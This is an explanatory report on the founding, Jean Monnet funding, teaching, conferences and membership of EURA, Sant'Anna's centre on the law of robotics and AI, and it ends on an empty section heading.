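# EURA, the Jean Monnet Centre on the regulation of robotics and AI at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna: founding, funding and structure

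## How EURA came about: Sant'Anna, the RoboLaw project and a first Jean Monnet grant

EURA is a university centre in Pisa, Italy, that studies how European law should treat robots and artificial intelligence (AI). It belongs to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and began work in October 2018 as a Jean Monnet Centre of Excellence, a label the European Union gives to a university centre together with a three-year grant. The name is pronounced "jura", the Latin word for rights, according to Sant'Anna's *EURA*. The centre calls its subject ELSE, short for the ethical, legal, social and economic implications of a technology. Nearly everything published about EURA comes from the centre or from Sant'Anna, but official EU records cover some of the work that led up to it, so part of the story can be checked.

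Sant'Anna is small, and the World Economic Forum's *Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna Pisa* describes it as a public university "with special autonomy", a status that only a few Italian schools of advanced study hold. It covers the applied and social sciences, from law and economics to biomedical engineering, so it already employed both lawyers and robot builders. Its BioRobotics Institute alone hosts about 200 researchers. EURA's director, the private lawyer Andrea Bertolini, works at another of its institutes, the Institute of Law, Politics and Development (DIRPOLIS). EURA describes DIRPOLIS as a research centre for law, economics and political science, with interests ranging from European private law to political philosophy.

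The money came from Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education, training, youth and sport. Its Jean Monnet Actions fund teaching, research and debate on the European Union. The European Education and Culture Executive Agency (EACEA) in Brussels selects the projects and manages the grants. Its *Jean Monnet* page for 2014 and 2015 has the call for proposals, the selection results and the reporting rules for the winners. Before its robotics lawyers applied, DIRPOLIS had already taken part in a Jean Monnet project against Euroscepticism, starting in September 2014. Sant'Anna describes that project in *More Europe to overcome the crisis*.

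### From a rubbish cart to RoboLaw

Sant'Anna's engineers and lawyers started to work together in 2009, over a robot that collected rubbish. An EU project, DustBot, was developing machines that moved through towns on their own to help with the door-to-door collection of sorted waste. One of them, DustCart, spent two months on trial in Peccioli, in the province of Pisa. The trial raised questions that nobody had a ready answer to: what such a machine was under the highway code, whether it needed insurance and type approval, and who was liable if it caused damage. Sant'Anna gave this account in the press release for RoboLaw's launch, *Arriva il "libro bianco" sul "diritto robotico"*, and promised that RoboLaw would answer the questions. EURA attributes the partnership between DIRPOLIS and BioRobotics to RoboLaw and the teaching project that followed it. The press release is the older account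 and identifies a specific place and machine, so 2009 looks like the better date.

RoboLaw began on 1 March 2012 under the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU's research budget at the time. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at Sant'Anna, coordinated it. The partners at the launch were Sant'Anna, Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading in Britain and Humboldt University in Berlin; Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich became the fifth. Tilburg already had an institute for law, technology and society with thirty researchers, according to RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium*. This is hard to reconcile with Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's current claim that EURA is "the first hub for research on law and technology created in Europe", which could be true at most for robotics alone.

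The project cost about €1.91 million, and Heller's 2012 report for the robotics site Robohub put the total at €1.9 million. The EU paid €1,497,966 of that, a figure the Munich team published in RoboLaw's *Project Description*. Sant'Anna received about €659,000 of the EU money, or 44 percent, the largest of the five shares. The project was planned for 24 months but ran for 27, until the end of May 2014.

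According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project aimed to find out how bionics, neural interfaces and similar technologies affect binding rules ("hard law") and non-binding ones ("soft law"), and to finish with guidelines for the European Commission. In the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the partners expressed this aim as two questions: whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable for robots, and how developments in robotics affect the norms, values and social processes that people care about.

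On the first question, they surveyed the law on safety, liability, intellectual property, data protection and contracts, and compared cases across countries including Italy, Germany, the United States, Japan and China. They found no jurisdiction in which a robot was a legal person, so a robot could not be liable for damage, though its maker, owner or user could. Proof was the hard part, because a victim may struggle to trace harm back to anything a person did when a machine learns and reacts to surroundings that nobody fully controls. The partners did not think stricter liability was an obvious remedy. It might make robots safer and more acceptable to the public, but it might also deter manufacturers from making useful products.

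They concluded that "robotics" was too broad a field for a single verdict and studied four applications separately. Tilburg studied automated cars, found that product liability might well delay their arrival on the market, and suggested insurance to soften the effect. Sant'Anna and Munich studied surgical robots. They noted that EU rules on medical devices already regulated the machine but did not cover surgeons' training in using it, so they proposed a European certificate with a final exam. Sant'Anna studied prostheses and care robots on its own.

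On 24 September 2014 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a workshop on upcoming issues of EU law. At the committee's request, Bertolini, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Palmerini wrote a paper for it, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe". The Parliament published the paper in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). The day after the workshop, Sant'Anna announced in *Presentate le prime linee guida del "diritto robotico"* that the two had presented RoboLaw's guidelines to the Parliament and the Commission in Brussels.

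Their advice started from the case-by-case approach. They argued that "robot" is not a technical term and covers automatic vacuum cleaners as well as exoskeletons. Liability law both pushes manufacturers to make safe products and compensates people who get hurt, and they proposed separating these two functions. Technical standards from independent European bodies would address safety. If that worked, the law could exempt manufacturers from some liability, and compulsory insurance would pay the victims. For prostheses, they suggested an automatic compensation fund, financed by part of the sale price, that would pay without a finding of fault. In the paper for the committee, they went further and floated legal personality for personal robots, on the model of a corporation.

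It is harder to say how much this influenced the Parliament. Sant'Anna wrote in *Teaching body*, a web page for its later summer school, that the guidelines "triggered political debate" and led the Parliament to set up a body on the regulation of robotics, but only Sant'Anna makes this causal claim. The Parliament's own publication confirms that the committee asked for the paper, which suggests that some members were already interested.

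RoboLaw left Sant'Anna with an approach to the subject and a small group of people who had worked on it for two years. Bertolini had started working on law and robotics through the project in 2012. In the 2014 paper, he and Palmerini called for a "functional" approach, in which lawmakers look first at how an application affects people and their rights, and less at how autonomous the machine is. EURA still describes its approach as interdisciplinary and "functional-based".

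### "Europe Regulates Robotics"

Bertolini explained the next step in Robohub's *Europe regulates robotics* (2017). When RoboLaw ended, he wrote, the team saw that lawyers and engineers needed different training. Lawyers often knew too little about the machines, so they assumed far-fetched developments or misidentified the central issue in a legal problem, as with the notion of autonomy. He thought this poor analysis could end up in legislation as well as scholarship. Engineers, meanwhile, were not equipped to follow legal and philosophical debates about their own devices. EU law was also moving towards protection "by design", where a device has to safeguard privacy or other rights through the way it works, so engineers have to think about law early in development. The article was partly an advertisement for that summer's course, but its diagnosis fits RoboLaw's finding that the word "robot"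 covers a wide range of machines.

The remedy was a Jean Monnet Module, a small three-year grant for a course or set of courses on an EU subject. The University of Palermo's *Guidelines Jean Monnet Modules* gives the minimum as 40 teaching hours per academic year. For the 2015 call, according to Europlan's *Jean Monnet Activities*, the EU calculated the grant by multiplying a national hourly teaching rate by the 120 hours required over three years, then adding 40 percent for travel, materials, publicity and other costs. One purpose of these modules, according to Up2Europe, a directory of EU funding, is to bring a European angle into studies that are mainly about something else, so a course on robots was a good fit.

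Sant'Anna's module, "Europe Regulates Robotics", ran from 1 September 2015 to 31 August 2018. According to the summary of the application in Up2Europe's *Europe Regulates Robotics*, the applicants promised a summer school each year, open to students from law, politics, engineering, philosophy and economics, and two seminars mainly for Sant'Anna's students. They also promised a website, videos, course materials, articles, a book and an international conference. They hoped to influence policy even in countries outside the EU, which was ambitious for a teaching grant.

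The first school took place on 11-16 July 2016. Sant'Anna planned 40 hours of lessons, according to its announcement, *Ethical, legal, and economic issues in robotics* (2016), enough for the school alone to meet the yearly minimum for a module. Participants could earn two university credits if they passed a final test and attended at least 90 percent of the classes, according to Sant'Anna's brochure. Bertolini wrote on Robohub that the classes began with RoboLaw's method and then covered autonomy, liability models, privacy, robot testing and design, machine ethics, human enhancement and innovation management. The students also visited the BioRobotics laboratories in Pontedera, where the researchers explained their own machines.

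Most of the teachers came from Sant'Anna, and most of the professors among them had worked on RoboLaw, according to Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna. Bertolini coordinated the school and taught alongside Palmerini; Pericle Salvini, who had been RoboLaw's project manager; the political philosopher Alberto Pirni; the robotics researcher Fabio Bonsignorio; and Giuseppe Turchetti and Alberto Di Minin from management. Turchetti and Di Minin added business and health economics, which had been marginal in RoboLaw.

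The only account of the students is Bertolini's. He described the first class as international, with many doctoral students in law, philosophy, engineering and management from universities including Edinburgh, Cambridge, the Sorbonne, Vienna and Bologna. Others came from robotics companies, legal and business practice, and the EU institutions. He did not say how many students there were. Five of them later took part in the 2017 European Robotics Forum in Edinburgh, and he wrote that more were working and publishing in the field.

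The second school ran on 3-8 July 2017, again with 40 hours of lectures, according to Sant'Anna's *Sant'Anna School has launched the second edition of the summer school*. Sant'Anna's *About the Summer School* dates the third to 2-7 July 2018, and Summer Schools in Europe's *The Regulation of Robotics in Europe* gives the fee as €600. EURA later used almost the same format. The 2022 school, described in Sant'Anna's *Summer School in "The regulation of Robotics & AI in Europe"*, offered 40 hours and two credits, but it added AI to the title and was funded by a different Jean Monnet grant.

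The module also helped maintain access to EU policymakers. In April 2016 the Legal Affairs Committee invited Bertolini to a public hearing, where he was to argue for what he called risk management. As Sant'Anna summarised it in *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* (2016), this approach places liability on whoever is best able to reduce the risk and deal with the harm, rather than on the person who acted negligently. Insurance then spreads the cost among those who use the technology.

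Three months later Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on robotics, came to Pisa to open the first summer school. The Parliament's recommendations on civil law rules for robotics were still a draft. Mihalis Kritikos, a policy analyst at the Parliament who had helped write the draft, also came, as did Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of biorobotics at Sant'Anna, Italian parliamentarian and former education minister. Sant'Anna announced Bjoern Juretzki, a policy officer at the European Commission, as a guest for 2017. These visits gave students a direct view of how EU rules are made, but they are weak evidence that Sant'Anna influenced those rules.

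Some of these ties lasted. Principato (2016), in *Regulating Robotics*, announced the first school's opening ceremony, which took its title from the 2014 paper, "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe". In July 2022 the centre held an event under the same title, with "AI" in place of "Robotics" (EURA, *Regulating AI*). Carrozza, by then president of Italy's National Research Council, was again among the speakers.

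### The 2018 conference and the Commission's plan for AI

The module's closing conference took place in Pisa on 27-28 September 2018, four weeks after the grant period ended, as part of the city's International Robotics Festival. EURA announced that thirty experts in law, ethics and engineering would take part, along with policymakers and people from industry. It also presented the conference as the centre's first event, with regular activities to start in October. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Europe Regulates Robotics* lists the launch of work on INBOTS, an EU project on robots that work closely with people, as another purpose of the conference.

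The module had been about robots, but the conference was to discuss "the European Approach to AI and advanced robotics". The European Commission had set out its plans for AI five months earlier, on 25 April 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a communication, which is a policy paper without the force of law. It defines AI as any system that analyses its surroundings and acts with some autonomy to reach a goal, whether the system is pure software or is built into a machine such as an advanced robot or autonomous car. Under this definition, the robots that Sant'Anna's lawyers had studied since DustCart were part of a larger field.

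The Commission aimed to strengthen the EU's technological capacity and the use of AI across the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the Union's values. EURA repeats all three aims nearly word for word in its statement of purpose, and says it means to "identify, assess, discuss, and promote" the European approach. A centre that takes EU money both to assess a policy and to promote it has to keep those two jobs separate.

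The reference point also suited the people who chose it. The Commission cited the Parliament's recommendations on robotics, which Delvaux had come to Pisa to discuss in draft. It wanted to modernise education and training under its second aim, and promised guidance on the EU's product liability rules under its third. Bertolini had been advising the Parliament on those rules since 2014.

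## The Jean Monnet grant: its rules, the programme it paid for and its end

EURA's funding came from the 2018 round of the Jean Monnet Actions (call for proposals EAC/A05/2017). Applications closed on 22 February 2018, two months before the Commission published the AI plan that EURA now cites as its reference point. Sant'Anna must therefore have added the plan to the centre's mission after applying.

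### The rules of the grant

The rules for that round are in the European Commission's *Erasmus+ Programme Guide* (2017). Only universities could apply, not individual academics, and those in the EU had to hold the Erasmus Charter for Higher Education, the certificate that admits them to the programme. The grant ran for three years, during which the university had to keep the centre's activities going and ask EACEA in writing for approval to replace the academic in charge.

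A university could have only one funded centre at a time, so no other group at Sant'Anna could win a Jean Monnet centre, even on a different EU subject, while EURA had its grant. The previous year's version of the rule, in the European Commission's *Jean Monnet Centres of Excellence*, lacked the words "at the same time", so a strict reader could have taken it to mean that a university could only ever have one centre.

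The EU paid up to 80 percent of a centre's eligible costs, to a maximum of €100,000. To get the full amount, a university needed eligible costs of €125,000 and had to cover the other €25,000 itself. A centre's grant, unlike a module's, depended on actual spending on staff, travel, teaching, equipment and subcontractors. Equipment could make up at most 10 percent of these direct costs, and subcontracting at most 30 percent. The university could also claim up to 7 percent of the direct costs for overheads such as premises and electricity.

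The ceiling was more than three times the €30,000 available for a module, but it was small for research, at about €33,000 a year over three years. The EU had paid fifteen times the ceiling for RoboLaw, and Sant'Anna's share alone was more than six times the ceiling. A Jean Monnet centre could pay for conferences, visiting speakers, courses and perhaps part of a junior researcher's salary. For research like RoboLaw's, it needed people already on the university's payroll or separate contracts.

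Sant'Anna can have received at most €100,000. Web searches do not turn up EURA's entry in EACEA's selection results, so its project number and the exact sum remain unknown. The evidence that the grant came from this call is Sant'Anna's announcement of the centre's first summer school, which cited the call number.

### Winning the grant

Experts scored each application out of 25 on each of four criteria: relevance, project design, team quality, and impact and dissemination. An application needed at least 60 points in total and at least 13 on each criterion.

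Sant'Anna's bid had a clear disadvantage under the relevance criterion, because the Commission gave priority to institutions and academics that had not yet received Jean Monnet money, and both Sant'Anna and Bertolini had. But the Commission also wanted centres to reach students from faculties that do not normally deal with EU matters. A centre that taught EU law to robotics engineers could do that more easily than one in a department of European studies.

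In a January 2018 presentation to prospective applicants, EACEA reported that it had received 1,177 applications for all types of Jean Monnet grant in 2017 and selected 228, about one in five. Seventeen of the 228 were Centres of Excellence, down from 26 the year before. For 2018 it expected a budget of about €12 million, plus €3.5 million for certain countries outside the EU. Applicants were to hear the outcome in July, and projects were to start on 1 September.

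The results came out on 19 July 2018, according to *EU external actions in the contested global order* (2018), in which the Polish university AMU describes a centre it won in the same round. A start on 1 September would have come right after Sant'Anna's module ended, and would explain why EURA could call the conference later that month its first event.

On 15 October 2018, Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna introduced EURA as Europe's "first hub" for research on law and technology. That claim is wrong, because the institute at Tilburg is older. Sant'Anna may have meant the first centre devoted to regulating robots and AI, which would be harder to disprove, but it offered no evidence for that either. The Jean Monnet label does not support either claim, because the Commission's guide defines every Jean Monnet centre as a "focal point of competence and knowledge". EURA describes itself in nearly the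 same words.

### Four goals

EURA's stated goals are to build a multidisciplinary academic community, offer advanced teaching, bring academics and policymakers into dialogue, and encourage informed debate among the public.

These goals closely follow the functions the Commission set out for centres in its guide. A centre was to lead research on particular EU subjects, develop teaching material, and act as a think tank by encouraging debate about the EU. EURA's academic community corresponds to the research function and its courses to the teaching function. EURA divided the think-tank function into two goals, one for officials and one for citizens. The Commission also expected centres to publish their research systematically. EURA has no separate goal for this, although when Sant'Anna announced the centre it promised policy papers and articles, as well as workshops, PhD courses, summer schools,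 prizes, boot camps, blogs and online videos.

### Courses

Teaching is the best-documented part of the programme. The first summer school under the new grant ran from 1 to 6 July 2019. It kept the earlier module's format of 40 hours and two credits, but Sant'Anna restarted the edition numbering at one.

By July 2022 the summer school had reached its fourth edition, according to the rector's decree in the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *The Regulation of Robotics & AI in Europe* (2022). The attendance requirement had fallen from 90 to 85 percent. Attending in Pisa cost €650, up from €600 for the last school under the module, and attending online cost €350 if the director agreed. The best-ranked applicant received a scholarship, according to DIMT's *International Summer School, Sant'Anna di Pisa*. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna capped the course at 30 participants and aimed it at advanced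 students, young researchers and professionals. A full class paying the on-site fee would have brought in about €19,000, more than half of what the grant could provide in a year.

The subjects had also changed since the module's first school. AI4Europe's *EURA Summer School "The Regulation of Robotics & AI in Europe"* (2022) starts its list with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which was then still a proposal. It also lists AI in public administration, machine evidence in criminal trials, human-rights impact assessments and virtual humans. Liability, data protection and biorobotics remained on the programme.

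EURA designed a shorter course for business, the Industry 4.0 Innovation Boot Camp. "Industry 4.0" is a common term for highly automated, networked manufacturing. EURA planned the first edition for Pisa and later scheduled the 2020 boot camp online, with 24 hours of teaching over two long weekends, on 17-19 and 24-26 September. It was for lawyers, consultants, and engineers, investors and entrepreneurs who wanted to sell robots and AI or use them in production. Participants needed no legal training. The topics were privacy by design, certification and technical standards, liability and insurance, and intellectual property.

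EURA also announced a doctoral course, "The Law and Economics of Technological Innovation: Robotics and AI". The centre thus planned teaching at three levels, but these announcements do not show how many people enrolled or what they learned. The Commission's impact criterion included the quality of measures for evaluating teaching, so Sant'Anna's application should have explained how the centre would evaluate its courses.

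### Workshops and conferences

EURA's workshop series began on 15 January 2020. At each workshop an invited researcher presented new work for discussion. The first speaker was Fabio Fossa of the University of Turin, whose paper "I Don't Trust You, You Faker!" was about whether people can have relationships of trust with artificial agents. EURA set aside five and a half hours for the event. A second workshop, on AI, human rights and European values, followed on 5 February. The series was still running in summer 2022, when the EURA home page advertised sessions on machines that make promises and on contract law for automated decisions.

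The centre called its main conference annual, but the third edition did not take place until December 2022, more than four years after EURA began. The first was about social robots, which imitate human behaviour and which EURA described as designed to become "your new best friend". These robots can give users the impression that they are alive or self-aware, though they are neither. The conference was to discuss whether the law should permit this deception or ban some uses of it to protect human dignity and self-determination. EURA (2019) set this theme in its call for papers for the Young Scholars Prize, a yearly competition whose winner presents a paper at the conference. The centre later extended the deadline to 14 October, so the conference cannot have taken place before autumn 2019.

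The second conference, on 8-9 April 2021, was free and online. Its theme, set out in EURA's *Regulating UncertAInty* (2021), was how to regulate a technology that is still changing. The speakers were to discuss whether ethics can serve as a tool of regulation, whether rules for AI should be local, regional or global, and whether private companies have the democratic legitimacy to help write them. They were also to discuss when lawmakers should act, since early rules may discourage innovation and late ones may merely react to the market. Sant'Anna's group had started with a much narrower subject, the liability of robot makers.

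The third conference took place in Pisa on 1-2 December 2022. Its title, *The Gift of the Evil D-AI-ty*, refers to a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in which a deity offers a society a gift that will make life more pleasant in exchange for the lives of a thousand young people every year. Calabresi's students are surprised to learn that the gift is no different from the car. The organisers applied this to AI in EURA's *The Gift of the Evil D-AI-ty. Regulating Data and AI in Europe* (2022). They argued that people accept the harm that comes with a useful technology, and that the law has to help decide how much harm is acceptable.

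The discussion was mostly about how the EU's data rules and AI rules affect each other. Four panels covered civil liability, the digital economy, contracts, and what should come after the current laws. The programme lists twenty speakers and chairs, including two European Commission officials, a Microsoft lobbyist and academics from London, New York, Paris and several Italian universities. It also set aside an hour for the winner of the Young Scholars Prize. EURA had built a network that reached well beyond Pisa, which is the best evidence that it met its goal of creating an academic community.

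### Advice to policymakers

EURA promised to publish a policy paper every year. EURA's page *Policy paper* describes the paper as identifying issues early, assessing them and recommending action to lawmakers. The page names no paper, and a web search found none. Unless the papers went to officials privately, EURA seems not to have delivered them as promised.

EURA did advise policymakers in other ways. On 23 January 2019 Francesca Episcopo, one of its junior fellows, spoke to the European Parliament's committee on industry, research and energy about regulating new technologies, according to EURA. In July 2022 EURA invited Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and David Reichel of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights to its public event on regulating AI.

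The centre's most substantial work was five studies, which it describes in its *Study on the Liability of Online Platforms*. Three were for the Parliament. The first, by Bertolini, Episcopo and Nicoleta-Angela Cherciu, examined when online platforms should be liable for illegal or harmful content and set out options for an EU liability regime. The other two covered civil liability for AI and the rules for civilian drones, including registration and compulsory insurance.

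The study on AI liability developed the risk-management approach that had been Bertolini's subject at the Parliament's 2016 hearing. It recommended separate rules for different technologies. It also recommended strict liability, which applies even without fault, so that an injured person would have a single party to sue. This would address the problem of proof that RoboLaw had identified, because the victim would not have to work out which of several companies made the mistake. The study tested the approach on four cases.

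The European Commission commissioned the remaining two studies, which Bertolini's team carried out with the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy VVA. One covered the safety of health and wellbeing apps. The other covered testing, certification and liability for industrial robots and automated driving, at EU level and in eight member states. This was comparative research of the kind RoboLaw had done, which would have been difficult to pay for with €33,000 a year.

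By EURA's account, the centre was directly involved in three of the five studies. It says its director and two of its junior fellows wrote the one on platforms, and it credits the two for the Commission to an "EURA team". It lists the studies on AI liability and drones without saying what part the centre played. The Parliament and the Commission commissioned all five, so they probably paid for them separately from the Jean Monnet grant. The studies are therefore better evidence of the expertise of EURA's members than of what the grant achieved.

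### Reaching the public

EURA has less to show for its fourth goal. It planned an interactive website where citizens could learn about robots and AI, ask questions and raise concerns. The site has a page called "Give us ideas!", but it is unclear whether anyone used it. The home page shows two videos, both from 2019, and its menu has no blog, although Sant'Anna had promised one. For a general audience, the centre featured Laura Curino's play *Big Data B&B*, about technological development, at a festival in Genoa in October 2022. The second annual conference was also open to anyone online, but its questions were aimed at specialists.

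### When the funding ended

On the standard timetable, EURA's grant would have run from 1 September 2018 to 31 August 2021. AMU gives the same years for its own centre. If EURA's grant started only when its regular activities did, in October, it would have ended in September 2021.

*The Regulation of Robotics & AI in Europe* (2022), EURA's brochure for that July's summer school, still describes the course as "part of a three-year project" under the 2018 call. EACEA may have extended the project, though no available document confirms this. EURA had moved its boot camp and second conference online during the pandemic, and an extension to the end of 2022 would have given it time to hold a third conference, making one for each year of the grant. But Sant'Anna had used the same sentence in 2019, so the organisers may simply have copied it.

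Other material from 2022 does not settle the question. The rector's decree describes the summer school as "in partnership with" the Jean Monnet centre, which does not show who paid for it. The programme for the December conference uses the Jean Monnet label but does not mention a grant. BSC Brussels' *Andrea Bertolini*, an undated profile, describes the centre as "funded by the European Commission", but it probably predates December 2022, because it calls Bertolini an assistant professor and he was an associate professor by then.

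Since at least January 2025, Bertolini's university profile has described the centre as "previously funded" by the Commission, so the grant ended between August 2021 and January 2025. It much more likely ended in 2021 or 2022 than later, because a three-year grant would have needed a long extension to run past 2022.

The rules did not oblige Sant'Anna to keep EURA going after the grant ended. Applicants had to plan for follow-up, but the award criteria did not cover how a centre would support itself without EU money. Sant'Anna could then have applied for another grant. The terms have hardly changed. According to the European Commission's *Jean Monnet Centres of Excellence*, a grant is still worth up to €100,000 over three years, and each university can still have only one centre at a time. But EURA's 2022 brochure cites only the 2018 call, and there is no sign of a second award. Sant'Anna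 did plan to continue the teaching. The Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *Summer School "The Regulation of Robotics and AI in Europe"* listed another edition in the same format for the academic year 2022/2023.

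## Who makes up EURA: institutes, director, fellows and partners

### Five institutes and one office

EURA draws on five of Sant'Anna's institutes: DIRPOLIS, BioRobotics, Management, TeCIP and Economics. EURA writes on its website that "four Institutes" form the centre but then names all five. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna also counts five, so "four" is probably a slip. Sant'Anna writes that the five "were involved in the establishment of EURA", which does not imply that they had any role afterwards.

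EURA's *Departments* describes a different specialty for each institute. The lawyers work at DIRPOLIS. BioRobotics designs, builds and tests robots, including assistive and humanoid ones, as well as neural interfaces, which connect machines to the nervous system. TeCIP (technologies, communication, information and perception) studies how people interact with computers and robots. The Institute of Economics does empirical and theoretical research relevant to companies and public policy. The Institute of Management focuses on innovation, sustainability and health.

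Deciding who should insure a care robot, for example, takes most of these skills. An engineer can explain how the machine fails, an economist can estimate how insurance would affect the market, and a lawyer can work out who is liable today. But EURA describes the institutes in general terms and gives none of them a particular task in the centre. The Economics entry contains a stray sentence about the staff of Management. Only the BioRobotics entry mentions earlier work with the lawyers.

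There is little evidence of what the institutes other than DIRPOLIS contributed after 2018. The EURA website has research headings for law, philosophy and ethics, economics, management and engineering, but in the menu only the law heading links to a paper. Bertolini's "Robots as Products" was published in 2013, five years before the centre opened. Every junior fellow on EURA's lists since 2024 is a lawyer.

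The same website has pages on the centre's mission, activities, departments and network, but none for a statute, governing board or budget. Sant'Anna may have unpublished internal rules for EURA. The Jean Monnet grant did not require such rules, because the money went to the university. DIRPOLIS, where Bertolini holds his post, seems to handle day-to-day business. For example, EURA announced that DIRPOLIS had opened registration for the 2022 summer school.

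EURA is best described as a project and a label that DIRPOLIS runs with help from the other institutes, rather than as an institute itself. TeCIP alone has more than €10 million for its research, at least a hundred times EURA's entire grant.

### The director

Bertolini is EURA's "director and scientific coordinator", and much of its agenda is recognisably his. He is an associate professor of private law at DIRPOLIS and an adjunct professor at the University of Pisa. Sant'Anna lists his degrees as a joint degree from Sant'Anna and the University of Pisa, a doctorate in private law from Sant'Anna and a master's degree from Yale Law School. He is licensed to practise in Italy and New York.

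Besides the teaching module, he had coordinated the RELIABLE project since 2015, according to EURA's *Director & Scientific Coordinator*. The Italian research ministry funded the project, which dealt with the ethics and law of bionic limbs and exoskeletons. In 2018 he published an article on deception in human-robot interaction, and the following year EURA chose deception by social robots as the theme of its first conference.

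His main subject is who should pay when a robot or an AI system causes harm. He still takes the functional approach of his 2014 paper with Palmerini, judging a system by what it does rather than by its nature.

In the University of Liège's *Guest lecture in Artificial Intelligence and the revised product liability directive*, he set aside the idea that AI systems are moral agents, but he also rejected the "dogma" that giving them legal personality is inherently bad. These positions are compatible if legal personality is only a tool, as it is for companies. Lawmakers could then grant it where it solves a practical problem, without deciding whether the machine has a mind. The 2014 paper had already raised the possibility of legal personality for personal robots.

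At Liège he spent much of his time on the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers harm from defective products. He argued that the Commission's proposed separate directive on AI liability would cause more problems than it solved.

He objects to general rules for AI because the term covers too much. In *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist!"), the Spanish version of a 2022 article, Bertolini (2025) criticises lawmakers for using umbrella terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "robotics" for applications that have little in common. RoboLaw had already reached the same conclusion about the word "robot".

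In the book *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile* (2025), Bertolini starts by asking who pays for the damage when an AI system fails. Bertolini argues that a single approach is impossible because the law would have to treat self-driving cars the same way as very different systems.

The argument is convincing for machines with one job, such as surgical robots, because lawmakers can look at who uses them and what goes wrong. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may both draft contracts and give medical advice. Separate rules for each technology also leave courts to decide which category a new product belongs to. His proposal to make the party best able to control a risk strictly liable could help, but that party may change from one use to the next.

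Bertolini applied the same criticism to Italian law in 2025, when he gave evidence to the Italian Parliament on the government's AI bill. Sant'Anna Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in May that he warned that the EU's AI Act already defined an "artificial intelligence system" broadly and vaguely, and that the national bill also contained ambiguities. Italian companies would face unclear and potentially burdensome obligations under both.

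He also said the bill was poorly coordinated with labour law and data protection, and that its copyright provisions were inadequate. He wanted Parliament to clarify the creative role of humans and who must declare the use of AI. He asked for a larger role for the Data Protection Authority, since the AI Act and the EU's general data protection law are hard to reconcile. Sant'Anna Magazine introduced him as a professor at DIRPOLIS and a board member of the AI4Industry foundation, and did not mention EURA.

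The Italian government funds the AI4Industry foundation to help move AI research into companies. Bertolini joined it in 2024 after the Ministry of Economy and Finance nominated him. EURA calls him the foundation's "Legal Advisor", while Sant'Anna lists him as a member of the foundation's board. The difference may come from translation, since the Italian word *consigliere* can mean either an adviser or a board member. He is probably a board member, because a profile of him published by the Internet Festival, a technology festival in Tuscany, also describes him as one. Through the foundation, he helps promote industrial AI while also advising lawmakers on how to regulate it.

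The directorship mostly appears as one of his titles. For example, the European Parliament's summary of his study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* credits him as the external author and lists his EURA post after his professorship. This makes it difficult to separate the centre's influence from his own.

### Fellows, junior fellows and students

EURA sorts its other members into fellows, junior fellows, affiliated scholars and PhD students. The fellows include established academics from other universities. Two of them, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh in Vienna and the lawyer Luke McDonagh in London, are senior fellows. The junior fellows are early-career lawyers, several of whom also practise law. The categories overlap, because EURA has also listed PhD students as junior fellows.

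A junior fellowship is often an affiliation rather than a job. Maria Cristina Gaeta, for instance, holds her research posts at Suor Orsola Benincasa University in Naples. Other junior fellows worked at DIRPOLIS on projects with their own funding. Francesca Episcopo, who spoke to the European Parliament in 2019, was a research fellow at DIRPOLIS and worked on INBOTS and a study for the European Commission. The Jean Monnet grant was too small to employ many researchers.

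In April 2024 EURA listed six junior fellows: Episcopo, Gaeta, Nicoleta-Angela Cherciu, Mirko Forti and two lawyers identified only by their first names, Sira and Pierluigi. By July 2026 it listed four. Gaeta and Cherciu remained, and Federica Fedorczyk and Ludovica Sposini had joined. Sposini was already on EURA's website in July 2025.

The group lost much of its expertise in robots with these departures. Episcopo had worked on liability rules, insurance, technical standards and safety certification for robotics, which were also Bertolini's main subjects. Forti studied privacy, data protection and digital platforms, and worked at DIRPOLIS on Neuheart, another EU project. Sira specialised in criminal law and medical negligence. Pierluigi, then a doctoral candidate, wrote about technical standards as a form of regulation and about contracts that run automatically on a blockchain.

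The newcomers work on AI and online platforms. Sposini, a doctoral candidate at Sant'Anna, specialises in the regulation of digital platforms and advanced technologies and also has a research fellowship at the University of Milan. Fedorczyk has a doctorate in criminal law from Sant'Anna, with a dissertation on AI in criminal justice. Her interests include "smart prisons" and digital rehabilitation. Of the four current junior fellows, only Gaeta lists robotics among her research interests. The centre's courses and conferences had also shifted from robots to AI and data.

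Fedorczyk's project is the clearest example of new research under EURA's name. *Federica Fedorczyk*, a page from the Jean Monnet Program at New York University's law school, sets out her argument. She thinks the EU has concentrated on misuse of AI from the bottom up, by private people or companies, and neglected misuse from the top down, by the state.

Even a democracy may adopt mass surveillance in the name of short-term safety, and the AI Act contains exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration control. She doubts that the Act's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights is enough to limit those exceptions. The project examines whether Europe needs a wider legal framework to make AI more democratic. Its subject is very different from the insurance of care robots, and it is more critical of the EU than EURA's stated aim of promoting the European approach might suggest.

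EURA's website is a poor guide to what these people do now. In July 2026 it still described Fedorczyk as a fellow at New York University, but the Jean Monnet Program dates that fellowship to 2024-2025. The entries for Gaeta and Cherciu had not changed since the April 2024 version. Cherciu's entry describes her as a research fellow in private law at Sant'Anna "as of 2020", with work on platform liability and data protection. A listing on the site is weaker evidence of current involvement than a recent publication or event.

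### Vienna, London and Naples

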